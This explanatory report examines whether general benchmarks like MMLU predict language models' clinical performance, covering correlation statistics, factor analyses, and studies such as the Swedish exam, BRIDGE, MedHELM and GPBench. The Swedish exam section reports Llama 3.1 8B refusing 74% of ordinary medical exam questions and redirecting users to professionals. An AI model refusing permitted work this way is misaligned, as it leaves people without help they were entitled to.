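# Whether General Knowledge Benchmarks Such as MMLU Predict How Well Language Models Perform on Specialist Clinical Tasks

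## What MMLU and clinical evaluations measure, and what it means for one to predict the other

A large language model is a program that produces text. Developers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a common scoring rule. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), one of the best known, is a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from school mathematics to law and medicine. A hospital department that wants a model to help with diagnosis, sort patients by urgency or suggest treatments can look up an MMLU score in minutes, but results from its own specialty are much harder to find. *Taxonomy Portraits* (Nagarajan, Klotzman and colleagues, 2025) notes that leaderboards rank models by averaged benchmark scores and that these rankings affect which models health care organizations adopt.

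The department wants to know whether a model that scores 90% on MMLU will do the department's work better than one that scores 85%, and whether either will do it well enough. Evidence can answer one of these questions without answering the other.

### Four benchmarks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, 14,079 of them in the test set. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. Each question has four options and one right answer, so random guessing scores 25%. Originally, the researchers showed the model up to five solved examples before each question and took as its answer whichever of the letters A to D it gave the highest probability. The largest GPT-3 model of the day scored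 43.9%, and online workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts would score about 89.8%.

MMLU has no subject called simply "medicine". In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) selected the six subjects closest to medical knowledge, and most later work has used the same six.

| Medical subset | Test questions | Topic of a published sample question |
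|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 135 | The part of the brain that controls temperature, sleep and appetite |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | Features of Alzheimer's disease |
| College medicine | 173 | What determines success in sport |
| Medical genetics | 100 | Why the sickle cell gene variant became common in some populations |
| Professional medicine | 272 | The likely diagnosis of a breast lump |
| College biology | 144 | How a cell comes to have many-stranded chromosomes |

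The breast lump question is the closest to clinical work. A 19-year-old woman, whose mother died of breast cancer at 40, has found a firm, mobile 2 cm lump. The options are fibroadenoma (a benign growth, and the correct answer), fibrocystic changes, invasive carcinoma and a papilloma in a milk duct. The question includes the history and examination findings, and the correct diagnosis is one of the four options.

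Together the six subsets have 1,089 questions, less than 8% of the test set. A headline MMLU score therefore mostly reflects performance on other subjects, so it matters whether a reported "MMLU" score covers the whole test or only the medical subsets. The medical subsets are also small enough that chance can noticeably affect scores. If a model would get 85% right in the long run, its score on the 100 genetics questions could easily be seven points higher or lower. On all 1,089 questions, the margin is about two points.

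By early 2024 the leading models had clustered at 86% to 87% on MMLU, a state known as saturation. In response, *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, including health. It dropped 5,886 MMLU questions that more than four of eight small models had answered correctly, removed faulty items, added problems that need several steps of reasoning, and raised the number of options to as many as ten. Scores spread out again on the new test, where GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were nine points apart, compared with one point on MMLU.

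MedQA contains only medical questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, taking the questions from real and mock licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part, which most studies use, has 12,723 questions with four options each. Some ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient at length and ask for the most probable diagnosis, the next examination or the best treatment. The best system tested in the 2020 paper got 36.7% of the English questions right. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that models were reaching about 99% by 2025.

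HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has no answer options. The model writes a free-text reply in a health conversation, and a grader checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, report 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and sudden changes of topic of real patients.

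Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The score is the sum of points for the criteria the reply meets, divided by the sum of the positive points available. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that makes a medical assistant, gives an example. A clinician writes that a hemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The assistant's reply earns 7 points for mentioning fluid resuscitation. It misses 8 points because it gives no dose for the clotting factor. It also never tells the clinician to call for emergency help, so it misses another 10 points and receives a 10-point penalty. The total is −3 out of a possible 25, even though most of the reply's content may be sound.

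### Clinical tasks and how evaluators score them

In this report, a clinical task is one that resembles work with patients. Bedi and colleagues listed 121 medical tasks with the help of 29 clinicians, and many of these tasks, such as assigning billing codes and writing discharge instructions, have little to do with diagnosis. Five kinds of task matter most for a specialist department.

In a diagnosis task, the model reads a vignette, a short written description of a patient, and names the condition or lists the most likely candidates. In triage, it decides how soon the patient needs care, such as at once, within a day or not at all. It can wrongly judge a case less urgent than it is (under-triage) or more urgent (over-triage). In treatment tasks, the model chooses a drug, a dose or a procedure. Management tasks cover the whole plan, including tests, referral and follow-up. In record-reading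 tasks, no one has summarized the case, so the model has to find the relevant entries before it can reason about them. The review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, which sorts 39 benchmarks by whether they test knowledge, practice or both, describes one such test, MedAgentBench. It has 300 tasks in a simulated electronic record system with more than 700,000 data elements from Stanford.

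The simplest way to score a clinical evaluation is with an answer key. This works for diagnosis when a biopsy or the patient's later course has established the diagnosis, and for treatment when a guideline leaves one correct choice. Triage is rarely that certain, so evaluators usually ask several experts to rate each vignette and treat their consensus as the correct answer. A model can then lose points for giving the same answer as a reasonable minority of the experts.

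Free-text answers need a rubric or a human rating. Singhal and colleagues had clinicians judge each answer on twelve points, including agreement with scientific consensus, the extent and likelihood of harm, and missing content. For management, evaluators may compare whole assessments. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites a cardiology trial in which three blinded subspecialists compared cardiologists' unassisted assessments with those made using a system called AMIE. The subspecialists preferred the assisted version 46.7% of the time and the unassisted one 32.7%. This kind of comparison shows which of two assessments is better without establishing whether either is good.

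Clinicians also disagree with one another. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that in HealthBench's own check on its grading, physicians disagreed over whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. The model that does the routine grading agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed among themselves, between 55% and 75% of the time. Bedi and colleagues used a jury of three language models for free-text tasks and found an agreement coefficient of 0.47 between jury and clinicians, against 0.43 between clinicians. They had only 56 rated outputs, and the interval around the 0.47 ran from 0.10 to 0.69, so the jury's advantage may be due to chance. Random disagreement largely averages out across thousands of graded criteria, but a consistently strict grader lowers the score.

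The scoring rule matters as much as the grader. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional gives partial credit, whereas PhysicianBench counts a case as solved only if the model passes every checkpoint. Suppose each case has ten independent checkpoints and a model passes each one 90% of the time. The same model would score 90% with partial credit but about 35% under the all-or-nothing rule, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

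So neither MMLU nor a clinical evaluation is a pure measure of the ability it tests. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, object that exam questions often lack context a clinician would need, and that judge-based scores vary with the judge. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, found that 19 of 56 medical benchmarks assess a single dimension, such as accuracy. A weak correlation between MMLU and a clinical test can mean either that knowledge matters little for the task or that the clinical test is poor.

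### Three measures of correlation

To find out whether one test predicts another, researchers give both to the same models and compute a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. They commonly use three versions of this number.

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With x for the MMLU scores, y for the clinical scores and bars for their means,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

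Spearman's rho ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. Each model gets a rank on each test, and d is the difference between its two ranks. If there are n models and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Kendall's tau is the share of all pairs of models that both tests rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

The following scores are invented.

| Model | MMLU | Triage test | MMLU rank | Triage rank | d² |
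|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 55 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 86 | 62 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 88 | 60 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 90 | 58 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so rho = 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6. Of the ten pairs, seven agree and three disagree, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Pearson's r for the same five models is 0.92, and all three coefficients describe them correctly.

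Pearson's r is so high because model A scores far below the others on both tests. Without it, r falls to 0.57 and rho to 0.2. If model B is also removed, the three strongest models remain, and their order on one test is the reverse of their order on the other, so rho is −1. Correlations often weaken like this when the models being compared have similar scores, an effect called range restriction. This is a problem for the hospital department, which will probably be choosing among models like C, D and E.

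Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They compared the scores of 33 open models on nine medical question-answering tests, including the six MMLU subsets, and 35 of the 36 pairs of tests were significantly correlated. But the models fell into a strong group and a weak group, the latter made up mostly of smaller models, and for some pairs of tests few models scored between the two. The researchers warn that Pearson's r can be misleading in such cases. Two separate clusters of points will produce a high r even if the tests rank the models within each cluster differently.

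The value of −1 in the invented example is also unreliable. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in six. If the triage test had 100 vignettes, each score would have a standard error of about five points, which is more than the four-point gap between 62 and 58. The safest conclusion is that MMLU doesn't help in choosing among the three strong models, and it would take much more data to show that it is misleading.

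### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that MMLU predicts clinical performance may mean that models with higher MMLU scores also tend to rank higher on the clinical task. Rho and tau measure this agreement in ranking, which may be all a buyer needs to choose one model from a list.

The claim may instead be about level, meaning how well a model with a given MMLU score will do on clinical tasks. Correlation doesn't measure this. If the triage test in the example were harder and every model scored 20 points lower, rho, tau and r would not change, but model E would drop from 58% to 38%. The level gap is the difference between a model's knowledge score and its clinical score. It is 32 points for model E in the table, and it could be just as large if the two tests ranked the models identically.

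In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, two automatic graders marked the answers of the same 11 models. They ranked the models similarly, though a few models changed places, but one grader, GPT-5.1 with strict instructions, counted fewer criteria as met for every model. Either grader could therefore be used to rank the models, but determining whether a model met, say, 80% of the criteria would require first deciding which grader to trust.

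Forecasting a new model's clinical score requires fitting a line or curve to models with known scores on both tests, then reading off the value at the new model's MMLU score. The straight line through the five invented models predicts a triage score of about 64 for a model that scores 92 on MMLU, but among the three best models, triage scores fall as MMLU scores rise. The forecast also holds only for the vignettes, grader and scoring rule that produced the data.

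A third meaning concerns added information. The department usually knows something about a model already: its size, its release date, its scores on other tests. MMLU is useful in this sense only if it improves on that knowledge. The standard tool is the partial correlation, which measures how far two quantities still move together once a third has been taken into account:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ · r₂₃) / √[(1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²)].

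Suppose, again with invented numbers, that MMLU correlates with triage at 0.6, model size correlates with MMLU at 0.8, and size correlates with triage at 0.7. The partial correlation between MMLU and triage, controlling for size, is then (0.6 − 0.56)/0.43, or about 0.09. MMLU scores still predict how models rank on triage fairly well, but they add almost nothing if model size is already known. The same can happen with any two broad tests if a single underlying ability, called a general factor, accounts for most of the differences between models.

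### How uncertain a small sample is

Studies of this question often compare about a dozen models, and Bedi and colleagues tested nine. With so few models, the measured correlation can be far from the true value. For example, if a study of 11 models finds r = 0.6, the usual method for estimating this uncertainty, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 0.88.

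1. Convert r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal: z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.6/0.4) = 0.693.
2. Compute the standard error, which depends only on the number of models: 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√8 = 0.354.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors to either side for a 95% interval: 0.693 ± 0.693, which is 0 to 1.386.
4. Convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1): about 0 to 0.88.

If a study of nine models found a correlation of 0.6 between MMLU and clinical scores, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.11 to 0.90, so the two could be almost unrelated or very closely related. Narrowing the interval to between 0.39 and 0.75 takes about 50 models, and even that range includes both a fairly weak predictor and a good one. Two small studies that report correlations of 0.3 and 0.8 may therefore not contradict each other.

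The n in the calculation is the number of models. Adding patients makes each model's score more precise, but testing 11 models on 10,000 vignettes still yields only 11 points on the scatter plot. Fisher's method was designed for Pearson's r and is only approximate for rho. It also assumes that the models are independent draws. They seldom are, because several may come from one developer, share training data or be modified copies of the same original. Eleven such models can provide as little information as six or seven unrelated ones, in which case the interval should be wider than the formula gives.

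## The view that general ability carries over to clinical work

On one view, a high MMLU score suggests that a model will do well at clinical tasks like diagnosis, even though most of the questions are about other subjects, including law and mathematics. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the simplest explanation is that the scores depend mostly on a single underlying ability. Clinical tasks should draw on the same ability, because they involve reading long texts, following instructions and reasoning from evidence.

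The idea comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence contributed to performance on all of them. This general component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores in human test batteries, as Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). It accounts for a larger share of the variation in language models' scores.

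### One factor behind many benchmarks

Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce the correlations between every pair of tests. If one factor is enough, each test has a single loading, which is its correlation with that factor. The squared loading is the share of the variance in the test's scores that the factor explains.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied this method to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs models through a common set of tests. The researchers chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variance than random data of the same size would. One factor remained, and it accounted for 75% of the variance, which is the average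 of the ten squared loadings.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest loading on the general factor, at 0.943, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had the lowest, at 0.768. MMLU-Pro had a loading of 0.825. Tests that go beyond exam questions loaded about as heavily as MMLU-Pro, at 0.875 for reasoning over long documents, 0.861 for following precise instructions, and 0.818 for τ-bench, in which a model uses software tools to serve a simulated customer. The skills they test are closer to clinical work than most of MMLU is.

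Krakauer used MMLU itself, along with two mathematics tests, a programming test and GPQA Diamond. Only 19 models had scores on all five. A single component explained 90% of the variance, and MMLU's weight on it implies a correlation of about 0.98 between the two. Both figures are probably somewhat high because Krakauer used principal component analysis, which does not separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. The models also varied widely in ability, from Llama 2 70B Chat to the far stronger o1-preview, and this raises every correlation.

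*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) has the largest sample, 4,395 open models. It compares their scores on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks such as spotting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between two groups was 0.64, and one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the groups shared. But the correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93, and the lowest was between questions about sports and a puzzle about who is lying. So two tests can be almost unrelated even when a general factor dominates the whole set, and scores on a clinical task could also be weakly related to scores on a general benchmark.

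The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. Zhu's own data, covering 12 benchmarks, support one factor. The first factor was more than five times as large as random data would produce, while the second was well below the random level. But Zhu took the scores from Artificial Analysis, as Haznitrama and colleagues did, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

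### What one factor implies for a clinical task

With a single factor, a language model's standardized score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + uᵢ,

where g is the model's general ability, λᵢ is the test's loading, and uᵢ is everything peculiar to that test, including chance. Suppose these peculiar parts are unrelated to g and to one another. Then two tests have only g in common, and their expected correlation is the product of their loadings:

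r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂.

If MMLU and a clinical task both load at 0.9 on general ability, the expected correlation between them is 0.81. If the clinical task loads at only 0.6, the expected correlation falls to 0.54. In the second case, general ability explains 36% of the variance in models' scores on the clinical task. The other 64% comes from sources such as knowledge of the specialty, a tendency to refuse, or noise in the grading.

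How well MMLU predicts performance on a clinical task then depends on how heavily the task loads on the general factor, as well as on MMLU's own loading. A department can also get a better measure of the factor by averaging several benchmarks, because the parts specific to each test partly cancel out. If eleven tests each load at 0.825, as MMLU-Pro does, their average correlates at about 0.98 with the factor.

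| Loading of the clinical task | Expected correlation with MMLU-Pro alone | Expected correlation with the average of eleven such tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Averaging helps most when the clinical task has a high loading and does little when the loading is low. None of the four factor analyses included a dedicated clinical test, so they don't show how high this loading is. Estimating it requires giving the same models both general and clinical tests.

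### The Swedish doctors' exam

*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) compares language models' MMLU scores with their scores on a medical exam. The researchers took 535 questions from the clinical exam for doctors in Sweden, each with five options and an average length of 230 words, and left out questions that relied on images. They tested 18 models on at least part of their benchmark, and 11 had scores on both the exam and MMLU. Across those 11, Pearson's r was 0.87 and Spearman's rho was 0.99. The 95% interval for Pearson's r, by Fisher's method, runs from 0.56 to 0.97, so the correlation is clearly positive but could be anywhere from moderate to nearly perfect.

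One model probably accounts for much of the difference between the two coefficients. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6% on the exam, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 42%. The newer model refused to answer 74% of the questions and advised the user to see a medical professional. Its score lowers Pearson's r because it lies so far below the line through the others. But with 11 models, a rho of 0.99 means that the two rankings differ by roughly one swap between neighbors, so Llama 3.1 8B must have ranked at or near the bottom on MMLU as well. Its refusals therefore lowered its exam score a lot but barely changed its rank.

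Moëll and colleagues left another unusual model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, out of the calculation because they found no MMLU score for it. It scored 52% on the exam, well below the 60% pass mark, although they describe Gemini 2.5 as fourth on a leaderboard based on users' preferences. The low score may partly reflect formatting, since they counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the option's letter. Including the model might well have lowered the correlation.

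A more basic objection is that the Swedish test, like MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam, and MMLU includes questions from practice material for medical licensing. In the one-factor formula, this means the two tests share some variation that the general factor doesn't explain, which raises their correlation above the product of their loadings. The 0.87 therefore can't be used as the expected correlation between MMLU and a task where the model must gather the facts or write a treatment plan.

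The same benchmark includes 464 questions on emergency cases and 666 on general practice cases, both closer to clinical work. Ranking the twelve models that have published scores on both sets and on the doctors' exam gives a rho of 0.92 between the exam and the emergency cases, and 0.91 for the general practice cases. This supports the view that one ability underlies performance on all three, though both figures fall to about 0.6 among the seven models with the highest exam scores. The case questions are also multiple-choice. Moëll and colleagues wrote the cases with the help of language models, and medical professionals had not yet reviewed all of the benchmark's questions.

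Results differ on the fourth part of the benchmark, which has 1,000 yes/no/maybe questions about medical research, translated from English. The weaker Llama models scored above 50% on it, while GPT-4.1 scored 37% and o3, the best model on the doctors' exam, scored 41%. Across the 14 models with scores on both tests, the rank correlation is −0.37. Moëll and colleagues consider this their least reliable test. "Yes" is the correct answer disproportionately often, so models that tend to answer "yes" gain points, and newer models do this less. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence against a general ability, but it shows that a test can cover medicine without loading heavily on the general factor.

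Moëll and colleagues conclude that general language understanding transfers to medical reasoning. They also warn that success on multiple-choice questions does not show that a model is ready for clinical use. Readiness depends on how well a model performs, not on how it ranks against other models.

### Model size and release date

Larger and newer models do better on almost everything, so MMLU may add little to what a department can learn from a model's size and release date.

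Part of the general factor does seem to come from model size and improvement over time. In Kearns's data, model size explains 47% of the differences on the main factor, and controlling for it lowered the average correlation between groups of questions from 0.64 to 0.48. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, but MMLU's correlations with the other four benchmarks were still between 0.76 and 0.79. In Zhu's data, the same kind of adjustment lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval around that drop includes zero.

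Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. In a statistical model that includes size and lets scores level off near their limits, two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, replace the one with 72%. But when Kearns left size out and kept the leveling off, the two largest factors still held 41% and 37%, so the split seems to come from letting scores level off, not from controlling for size.

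Prediction is a better test of whether scores add information beyond model size, and the results support the general view. Kearns withheld each of the 19 groups of questions in turn and predicted the highest-scoring fifth of models on it. Size alone gave the worst predictions for all 19 groups, with an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.47 and 1.16 for two methods that also used scores from the other groups. So even when a model's size is known, its benchmark scores can help predict its performance on other tests, at least similar ones.

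If a department is comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026, the trend over time reflects real progress, and MMLU will usually pick the better model, but so would choosing the newer one. More often, the candidates are all recent. Zhu points out that comparing models released around the same time holds the trend fixed, so the variation that remains after adjusting for release date is what matters. For the newest models, that may be less than the pooled figures suggest. Krakauer found that one component explained only 64% of the variance among models released since September 2024, but that result rests on four models and four benchmarks. With so few models, the share could not have been below a third even if the tests had been unrelated.

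Causes other than size and date are also possible. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers optimize for the benchmarks they know about. Internet text includes a good deal of medicine, so what a model gains from it could easily carry over to clinical work. Optimizing for well-known benchmarks would raise those scores together without necessarily improving anything else. Factor analysis can't distinguish between these two causes, because both produce the same pattern of positive correlations.

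### Tasks outside the standard set

A factor describes only the tests that went into the analysis, and scores on other tests may hardly follow it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models 140 visual puzzles in which the model must choose the picture that completes a pattern. Puzzle scores had a correlation of just 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved about 49% of the puzzles and GPT-5 about 28%, while three models did about as well as random guessing.

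With ten models, the 95% interval around 0.09 runs from −0.57 to 0.68, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning for two of the models because it used up their output limits. Still, the result is a reason for caution in specialties that depend on images, such as radiology and dermatology. Ten of the 11 standard benchmarks in the average contain no images, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model reads a scan.

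The results for work tasks are more encouraging. Zhu studied four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. In one, judges compare the quality of professional work products. The others test command-line tasks, banking procedures, and customer service with software tools. The analysis used 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings. Zhu predicted scores on each work benchmark from the other 11 benchmarks in the set, and tested the predictions on configurations not used to fit them.

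| Information used for the prediction | Share of variance explained on the withheld work benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| First of three factors | 11% |
| All three factors | 81% |

The plain average did far better than release timing and scale, and its 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88 between predicted and actual scores. The first factor's 11% probably doesn't seriously weaken the case for a general ability, because Zhu extracted three factors for this test although the data supported only one. The three overlap heavily and divide the shared ability among them, so the first factor captures only part of it and the plain average is the better measure of general ability.

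Using all three factors slightly improved the predictions of the linear methods, which fitted best, but worsened those of methods based on decision trees. The improvement means that the benchmarks contain some useful information that a single average misses. The work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. If clinical tasks behave like these work tasks, an average of general benchmarks would predict well how models rank on them.

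Two features of the study limit how far this finding applies to a hospital department. The 12 benchmarks did not include MMLU or MMLU-Pro, and an average of 11 tests is a steadier measure than any one of them. More importantly, when Zhu withheld one of the four work benchmarks, the other three stayed in the average, so the prediction could draw on tasks much like the one being predicted. Zhu did not run the stricter test of withholding all four at once, which would be closer to the position of a department that has a model's general scores but no clinical ones.

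## The view that exam scores say little about clinical work

People who doubt the value of exam scores argue that a multiple-choice question removes most of what makes clinical work difficult, so a high score shows competence in only a small part of the job. They can still accept that models have a general ability. The systematic review *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* concludes that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

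Exam scores can be criticized as insufficient, because models do worse on clinical tasks than on exams, or as misleading. For a department choosing between models, misleading scores would be ones that rank the models differently from their clinical performance. Most of the published evidence concerns the gap between exam and clinical performance rather than the ranking.

### What an exam question supplies

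An exam question supplies the relevant facts, but in a clinic someone has to obtain them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, tested this step with simulated patients. Each patient was a language model given the details of a real outpatient case and told to reveal only what the doctor asked about. The model playing the doctor could ask up to ten rounds of questions. Of the nine models scored, o1-preview took the best histories, but in a case of abdominal pain it did not properly establish how bad the pain was, whether it spread, or what triggered or relieved it. These details help distinguish appendicitis from an inflamed gallbladder, and an exam question would normally include them.

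Medical records contain such facts, but Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *BRIDGE* that clinical notes are full of abbreviations, acronyms and non-standard expressions, while exam questions use clean text.

An exam question also lists the candidate answers. To remove them, Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, had a language model rewrite 5,621 questions from Spanish exams for specialist training as open questions. One describes an irritable, yawning patient with muscle cramps, nausea, watering eyes and dilated pupils. A model answering the open question has to produce the diagnosis of opioid withdrawal itself instead of recognizing it in a list of four options.

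Only 2,769 of the questions, about half, remained after the conversion. The researchers dropped some because they made no sense without their answer options, such as those asking which statement is false. In a second round, they removed another 961 that had more than one valid answer. Exam writers avoid this problem by offering only one acceptable option, but a clinician can't assume there is only one.

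Clinical cases also tend to need several answers at once. Li and colleagues asked models for a diagnosis with its severity, any complications, the urgency, a decision on referral, a treatment plan and advice for the patient. Models often got the main diagnosis right but missed other parts. In one case of coronary artery disease, seven of ten models named the disease but did not classify the patient's heart function. Twenty-eight cases called for a treatment goal, such as a target blood pressure, and each model left the goal out in 11 to 18 of them.

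Finally, many exam questions are public, so models may have seen them in training. Partly for this reason, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the MedHELM study, kept 14 of its 37 benchmarks private. If familiarity with public tests explained much of the models' success, scores should be lower on the private benchmarks. But DeepSeek R1, one of the two best models in the study, averaged 0.81 on those and 0.72 on the other 23. The comparison is rough because many of the private tasks are simple classifications. Memorized questions may still inflate some exam scores, but these data don't show this.

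### How far scores fall on clinical tasks

The systematic review covers 21 knowledge benchmarks, 15 practice benchmarks and 3 that combine the two. The leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For the practice benchmarks, the review reports scores of about 46% on DiagnosisArena, 60% on HealthBench and 70% on MedAgentBench. By type of task, accuracy was 85% to 93% for retrieving facts, 50% to 60% for clinical reasoning and 40% to 50% for safety.

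Lucky guesses explain little of this gap. If a model can answer a share k of four-option questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 84% then corresponds to answering 79% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 90% to answering 87%.

A more serious problem is that the figures come from separate studies with different scoring rules. The 60% on HealthBench, for example, is a share of points, not of conversations handled correctly. The review also cites a closer comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written vignettes to 62.7% in dialogue with a patient. That drop probably shows the effect of removing the prepared summary better than the contrast between whole groups of benchmarks does.

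The most widely quoted gap between exam scores and clinical performance comes from BRIDGE, a benchmark on which Wu and colleagues tested 95 models. Its 87 tasks are taken from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that the best model scored as high as 92 on medical exams but 44.8 on BRIDGE. In the preprint, however, the 44.8 is Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on US licensing questions and 44.2 on BRIDGE, so the gap is almost the same size.

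The 44 is an average of different measures across very different tasks, so it does not mean that the model handled fewer than half of the tasks, as the news report claims. The best scores were 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another, 70.9 for classifying texts, 18.4 for answering questions in free text and 9.9 for assigning standard medical codes. The average is therefore a poor guide to performance in any particular use.

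Part of the gap also has little to do with medicine. When Wu and colleagues gave the models five solved examples before each task, 91 of the 95 improved. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 44.2 to 51.4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 55.5, the highest score in the study. Five randomly chosen examples can teach a model little medicine, but they show it which labels to use and how to format an answer. Some newer models have since been tested, and Medical Economics reported 107 models on the public leaderboard in June 2026.

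In MedHELM, the drop varies with the kind of work. MedHELM tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025: DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3, and two versions each of Claude Sonnet and Gemini. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Category of task | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63 | 0.77 |
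| Medical research assistance | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53 | 0.63 |

On MedQA, one of the study's decision support benchmarks, the same models scored between 0.75 and 0.92. Their scores for writing to patients were about as high, so scores don't always drop on practical tasks. But a jury of three language models marked most of the writing, and its ratings were generous, averaging 4.7 to 5.0 out of 5 for clarity. All three were also among the nine models being tested. Scores could be far lower on tasks with a checkable answer, ranging from 0.11 to 0.35 for calculating a medical value from a patient's notes.

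Unlike the other comparisons, Li and colleagues' study gave doctors the same tests as the models. Their benchmark, GPBench, has 3,661 exam questions and 70 real outpatient cases. Each case appears once as a written record and once as a simulated patient. Six general practitioners, two at each of three levels of experience, answered 200 of the exam questions and all the cases. Experienced general practitioners graded the doctors' and models' case answers against the same criteria. The table shows five of the ten models.

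| | Exam questions (%) | Written cases | History-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, more than 10 years' experience | 63.0 | 87.1 | 77.8 |
| Doctors, 5 to 10 years | 62.4 | 85.8 | 76.6 |
| Doctors, less than 5 years | 68.3 | 81.2 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.7 | 81.8 | not scored |
| o1-preview | 79.2 | 74.2 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.8 | 76.0 | 51.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.1 | 73.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 68.6 | 37.1 |

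Without the doctors, the first two columns would suggest that there is no gap at all. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same on the exam and on the written cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the cases. But the doctors scored far higher on the cases than on the exam, so most models went from ahead of the doctors to behind them. DeepSeek-R1 alone matched the least experienced group on the cases. (It has no score for history-taking because it largely failed to follow the instructions.)

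This makes the percentages in the other studies hard to interpret. A score of 44 on BRIDGE would be alarming if clinicians scored 90 but not if they scored 50, and Wu and colleagues report no human baseline. GPBench is better evidence of a shortfall, although it includes only six doctors and no models newer than January 2025. All the cases came from two Chinese medical centers, so a plan that followed another country's guidelines might lose points.

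The doctors' results also fit the skeptical view. The least experienced pair did best on the exam and worst on both clinical tests. This could easily be chance, since each group had only two doctors, but it is what one would expect if exam knowledge fades after training while clinical skill grows.

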